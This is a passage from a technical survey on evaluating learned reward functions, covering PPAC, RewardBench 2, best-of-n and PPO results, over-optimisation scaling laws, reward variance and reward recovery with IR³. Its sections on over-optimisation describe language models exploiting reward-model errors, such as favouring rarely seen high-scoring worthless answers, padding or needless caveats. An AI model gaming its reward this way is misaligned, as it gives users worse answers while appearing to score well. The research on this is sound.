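PPAC replaces the true reward with the order of the chain, so everything depends on that order being right. Wang and colleagues accept that demonstrations don't determine the true reward, but argue that they are enough to estimate the expert's action values. The trouble is that the values determine the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(S′, A′)]

where S′ is the next state and A′ the expert's action there. Anyone who knew Q, the expert's policy and the transition function could calculate R from this equation. Data that leave R undetermined must therefore leave Q undetermined too. If the walker always takes N, her walks show that N is the best route but not whether S or M is second best. The chain is really the product of one particular imitation algorithm, and a high PPAC means that the candidate reward agrees with it.

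Even with a perfect Q, a policy in the chain can be worse than the one before it, although Wang and colleagues state as a proven result that each is better than the last. Their claim is true for a single decision but can fail when one decision leads to another. Suppose the southern route costs 13, while the northern one has a fork where the right turn gives a total of 12 and the wrong turn 14. A bad walker goes north half the time and then takes the right turn only 1% of the time, for an average cost of 13.49. With α = 1, the first update makes her go north 73% of the time, because the expert would do well there. But she still takes the wrong turn 93% of the time, so her average cost rises to 13.63. The second update lowers it to 13.25. A correct cost function would therefore lose points for ranking the first updated policy below the original.

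The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 suggest that such reversals were rare or small in the two tests, but this check needs the true reward. Both tests also satisfied the method's assumptions almost by design, since the preferred trajectories came from a well-trained agent and the rejected ones from a single weaker agent. Human comparisons are usually messier, because one pair may contain two good trajectories and another two bad ones, so a rejected trajectory can be better than a preferred one from another pair.

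If the preferred behaviour isn't optimal, PPAC can penalise the correct reward. For example, in the completely dry field, where the walker keeps using the bridge out of habit, a chain that leads from M to N gets steadily worse, so the true cost function scores −1.

A good score can also mislead. The next table gives the walker's PPAC in the original field for two chains of five policies, using the correct action values and α = 1. The rejected policy takes M 80% of the time in one chain and S 80% of the time in the other, and it takes each of the remaining two routes 10% of the time.

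| | Rejected walks mostly by M | Rejected walks mostly by S |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate B | −0.9 | 1 |
| Candidate C | −0.7 | −1 |

Candidate B sends the walker through the mud, yet it gets a perfect score on the second chain. That chain mostly replaces S with N, which B ranks correctly, and includes too few muddy walks for B's error to affect the score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing a high PPAC as a necessary sign of a good reward, which certifies it only within the behaviour that the trajectories cover. A planner that optimises the reward may produce behaviour they don't cover.

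### Separating good trajectories from bad

A simpler test is to check only whether a learned reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, used it for two simulated robot tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and turning a pen in a robotic hand. They had trained new policies on the learned rewards in easier tasks, but for these two they collected equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories, scored them with each reward and measured how often the scores classified them correctly.

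They also calculated the correlation between learned and true rewards on single moves, and the two checks can give conflicting results. On the block task, the reward learned by Offline ML-IRL, an older method, had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a rank correlation of 0.53 with the true reward, but it classified only 43% of the trajectories correctly, when guessing would get 50%. On the pen task it classified 66% correctly, with similar Pearson and rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.43.

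One possible explanation is that small errors add up over a trajectory. Adding 1 to every step's reward leaves the correlation unchanged, but it adds 200 more points to a failed 300-step attempt than to a successful 100-step one. Potential shaping can also lower the correlations, because they are computed from the raw rewards.

The result of such a test depends on which bad trajectories it includes. If the good walks all go by N and the bad ones all go by S, candidate B classifies every walk correctly. If the bad ones go by M instead, candidate B gets every comparison wrong.

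## Held-out preference accuracy for language-model reward models

People can rank a language model's answers to a prompt much as they rank trajectories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers use such rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers with high scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that RLHF is closely related to IRL, although the data are comparisons between answers instead of an agent's own behaviour. Nobody knows the true reward here either. The standard test is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the right order.

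### From pairs of answers to a score

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. As in the earlier work on Atari games, the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of choosing each of two answers proportional to exp r(x, y). Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds

log[1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))]

to the total that training minimises, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the choices. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 73% and the pair adds 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the pair adds 1.31. Only differences matter, so raising the scores of all answers to one prompt by the same amount changes nothing.

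Accuracy counts only the signs of the reward differences, not their sizes. It is almost the same measure as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1 when there are no ties. Candidate A correctly orders all three pairs of routes across the walker's field, and B correctly orders only one. C orders one pair correctly, orders one incorrectly and ties the third.

People disagree with each other and with themselves, so even the true reward function would not reach 100% accuracy on their choices. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a large reward model as the true reward function and generated 300,000 noisy choices from it with the Bradley–Terry formula. The noise reversed 33.6% of the choices, so the true reward function would have an accuracy of only 66.4% on them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models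 for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the best dedicated reward model they tested agreed with 66.6% of real users' votes. We can't tell whether that is close to the best possible accuracy without knowing how noisy the votes are.

### RewardBench 2

A benchmark can avoid much of this noise by using answers that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench* (2024) popularised a format with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), usually gives the reward model one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the answers come from 20 language models or from people.

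| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as not using the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Wrong decision about whether to help | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
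| Ties | 102 | Not one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

A question in the ties domain might ask for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

Where the labels come from affects what a score means. For precise instructions, a program checks whether each answer follows the rule, and all four answers come from the same language model so they are otherwise similar in quality. For factuality, Malik and colleagues kept only prompts on which two language models agreed about which answer was accurate, and discarded around 30%. The remaining prompts are probably easier than average, and if both models made the same mistake, the wrong label is treated as correct.

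The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts about precise instructions count as much in total as the 495 about focus. With 160 prompts, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between reward models in that domain could easily be due to chance.

The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1. It has only 8 billion parameters, but it beat general-purpose models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). These are all 2025 models, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 of its prompts to develop written guidance for language models acting as judges, and most of the rest to test that guidance.

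### Selecting answers and training a model

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on these tests. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice mattered less. The correlation could therefore be lower for strong language models.

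The results were very different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows the range of results for each group of reward models.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
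|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the language model and its training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the language model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. The highest average, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Across the 14 reward models left after excluding three deliberately bad ones, the correlation between the benchmark score and the language model's average is 0.66 for best-of-16 selection but −0.72 for PPO.

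That negative correlation arises because the three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct have high scores and poor PPO results, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the result. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Their evidence for the effect of a different base is limited because all three examples share one base, but the gap persisted when they changed a training setting. The benchmark did identify the reward models bad enough to do serious damage.

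### Votes on nine trained language models

Frick and colleagues tested reward models by whether people preferred the language models trained with them. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then paired the top answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen answers without reinforcement learning. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

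The nine models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained copy scored 1178. Four of the reward models gave no measurable improvement, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters. With a 44-point lead, the best model would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst.

Accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was nearly zero for a coarser test, which checked whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models in the same order as people did. Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. However, Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left few differences for that benchmark to detect.

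With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and domains, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. They got a slightly higher correlation, 0.80, by judging each reward model on its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but such a small difference is hardly evidence for it.

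### Similar accuracy, different regret

To measure regret, researchers need a true reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, created one by training ten versions of a reward model with different shares of the training labels reversed. They treated each version in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

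share of gain = [V(π_L) − V(π₀)] / [V(π_R) − V(π₀)]

where π₀ is the original language model, π_L the one optimised for the copy, π_R the one optimised for the true reward, and V the average true reward.

The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The correlation also varied with the test prompts. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the results on mathematics. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlations by about 0.02 to 0.05.

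Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the true rewards are normally distributed with variance σ_r², and the reward model adds independent normal noise with variance σ². When selection raises the model's score by 1 point, the true reward then rises on average by

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

They calculated the link between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula:

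accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d) / π

Under this model, about 10% of the apparent gain is real when accuracy is 60%, half when it is 75%, and about 90% when it is 90%. Stronger selection never lowers the true reward under this model.

The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. With one version as the true reward, selecting from more answers almost never lowered the true reward. With another, it eventually lowered the true reward for nearly all the imperfect copies, including some about as accurate as copies in the first case. Errors concentrated in high-scoring answers can do much more harm than the same number of random errors.

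### A rare answer with a high score

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a small error on its training data and still lead to high regret. This can happen because the error is averaged over the answers in the data, but optimisation changes which answers the language model gives.

Suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. But one answer in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 and gets a score of 2. Only 0.02% of random pairs include such an answer, so the accuracy is 99.98%. A test set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none. The table shows what happens when the highest-scoring of n answers is chosen.

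| n | Chance of picking a worthless answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The reward model is excellent under moderate selection but does worse than picking at random when there are 10,000 answers to choose from. A language model trained on this reward without any limit would always give the worthless answer, so its regret would be as large as possible. Lowering the average error further would help only if it became low enough to rule out a serious mistake about an answer this rare.

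### Over-optimisation

This rise and fall in the true reward is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for human judges and training other reward models on its choices. They tracked how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point, using d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

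R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The entire gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), which is e times as far. In terms of KL, that is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same problem in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that this curve also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

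Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one by treating the problem as choosing the best of many independent, normally distributed rewards. The best of m such rewards is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, where σ is their standard deviation. A KL limit of K allows a choice among roughly exp(K) answers, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

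σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%. The formula also suggests letting K grow with log M, since a larger K adds no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation.

A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The outcome measured for each amount of data, M, was the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels were noiseless and 95–96% when they were noisy. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. But log M fitted about as well as √(log M) for the smallest reward model, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

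The experiments used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer with only human preferences can't do. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, so they don't show where to stop a real training run.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Besides over-optimisation, in which training changes a language model too much, a reward model can fail because training changes the language model too little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the second failure to reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the language model currently gives to a prompt.

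Suppose a language model gives a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time and an awful one almost never. Reward model X scores them 1, 0.99 and −1, which ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model Y scores them 1, −1 and 0, which ranks two of the three pairs correctly but puts the awful answer above the mediocre one. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards the good answer at a rate that depends on the difference between the good and mediocre answers' scores. That difference is 0.01 under X and 2 under Y, so the language model initially moves towards the good answer 200 times as fast under Y.

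Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. That proof uses a simplified language model in which every answer has its own adjustable probability. Multiplying all scores by a constant also changes the variance, so they put the reward models on a common scale in their experiments.

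Those experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward gave better results than training on the true one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues had already remarked in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. But slow training doesn't make a reward model wrong, since under X the language model would still improve with enough training.

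Reward variance may also help explain the results of Malik and colleagues, since best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO also depends on their spacing. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can produce high reward variance for one language model and low variance for another. Benchmarks that don't take the language model into account can't detect this difference.

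### Recovering the reward from a trained model

Sometimes the trained language model is available but its reward model is not. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use IRL to recover a reward from the difference between the language model before and after training. They assume that training maximised the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of this penalty. The reward is then

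R(x, y) = β log[π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π_E is the trained model, π₀ the starting model and Z(x) a number that depends only on the prompt. Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers. To avoid this, they show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to recognise the first. Z(x) cancels in this task, so the method can't determine how rewards compare across prompts.

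The method was tested on copies of Llama 2 7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two ordered 84–88% of pairs the same way. The top tenth of answers under each reward, where over-optimisation is most likely, overlapped by 89–93%.

The retraining test described earlier checks for errors that can be present even when the correlation is high. The next table compares the average result with other ways of copying the trained model. GPT-4 judged the direct comparisons.

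| Model | KL divergence from the trained model | Known reward | Wins against the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained model's answers | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, preferring the trained model's answers | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

By these averages, retraining on the recovered reward regained 94% of the improvement, slightly less than the 96–99% the paper reports. The KL divergence of 0.024 is about half the starting model's 0.046. DPO copied the trained model slightly better, but it doesn't produce a separate reward function, and Beigi and colleagues wanted one they could inspect. They split the recovered reward into features and found, for example, 22 that rewarded padding such as repetition and needless caveats. To find these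 features, they needed a set of answers already known to contain padding.

In this experiment, the five recovered rewards rank in the same order by correlation as by how much of the known reward was lost in retraining. Retraining used the same settings as the original training, including the limit on how much the model could change, so a rare answer that the recovered reward overrates might never have appeared.
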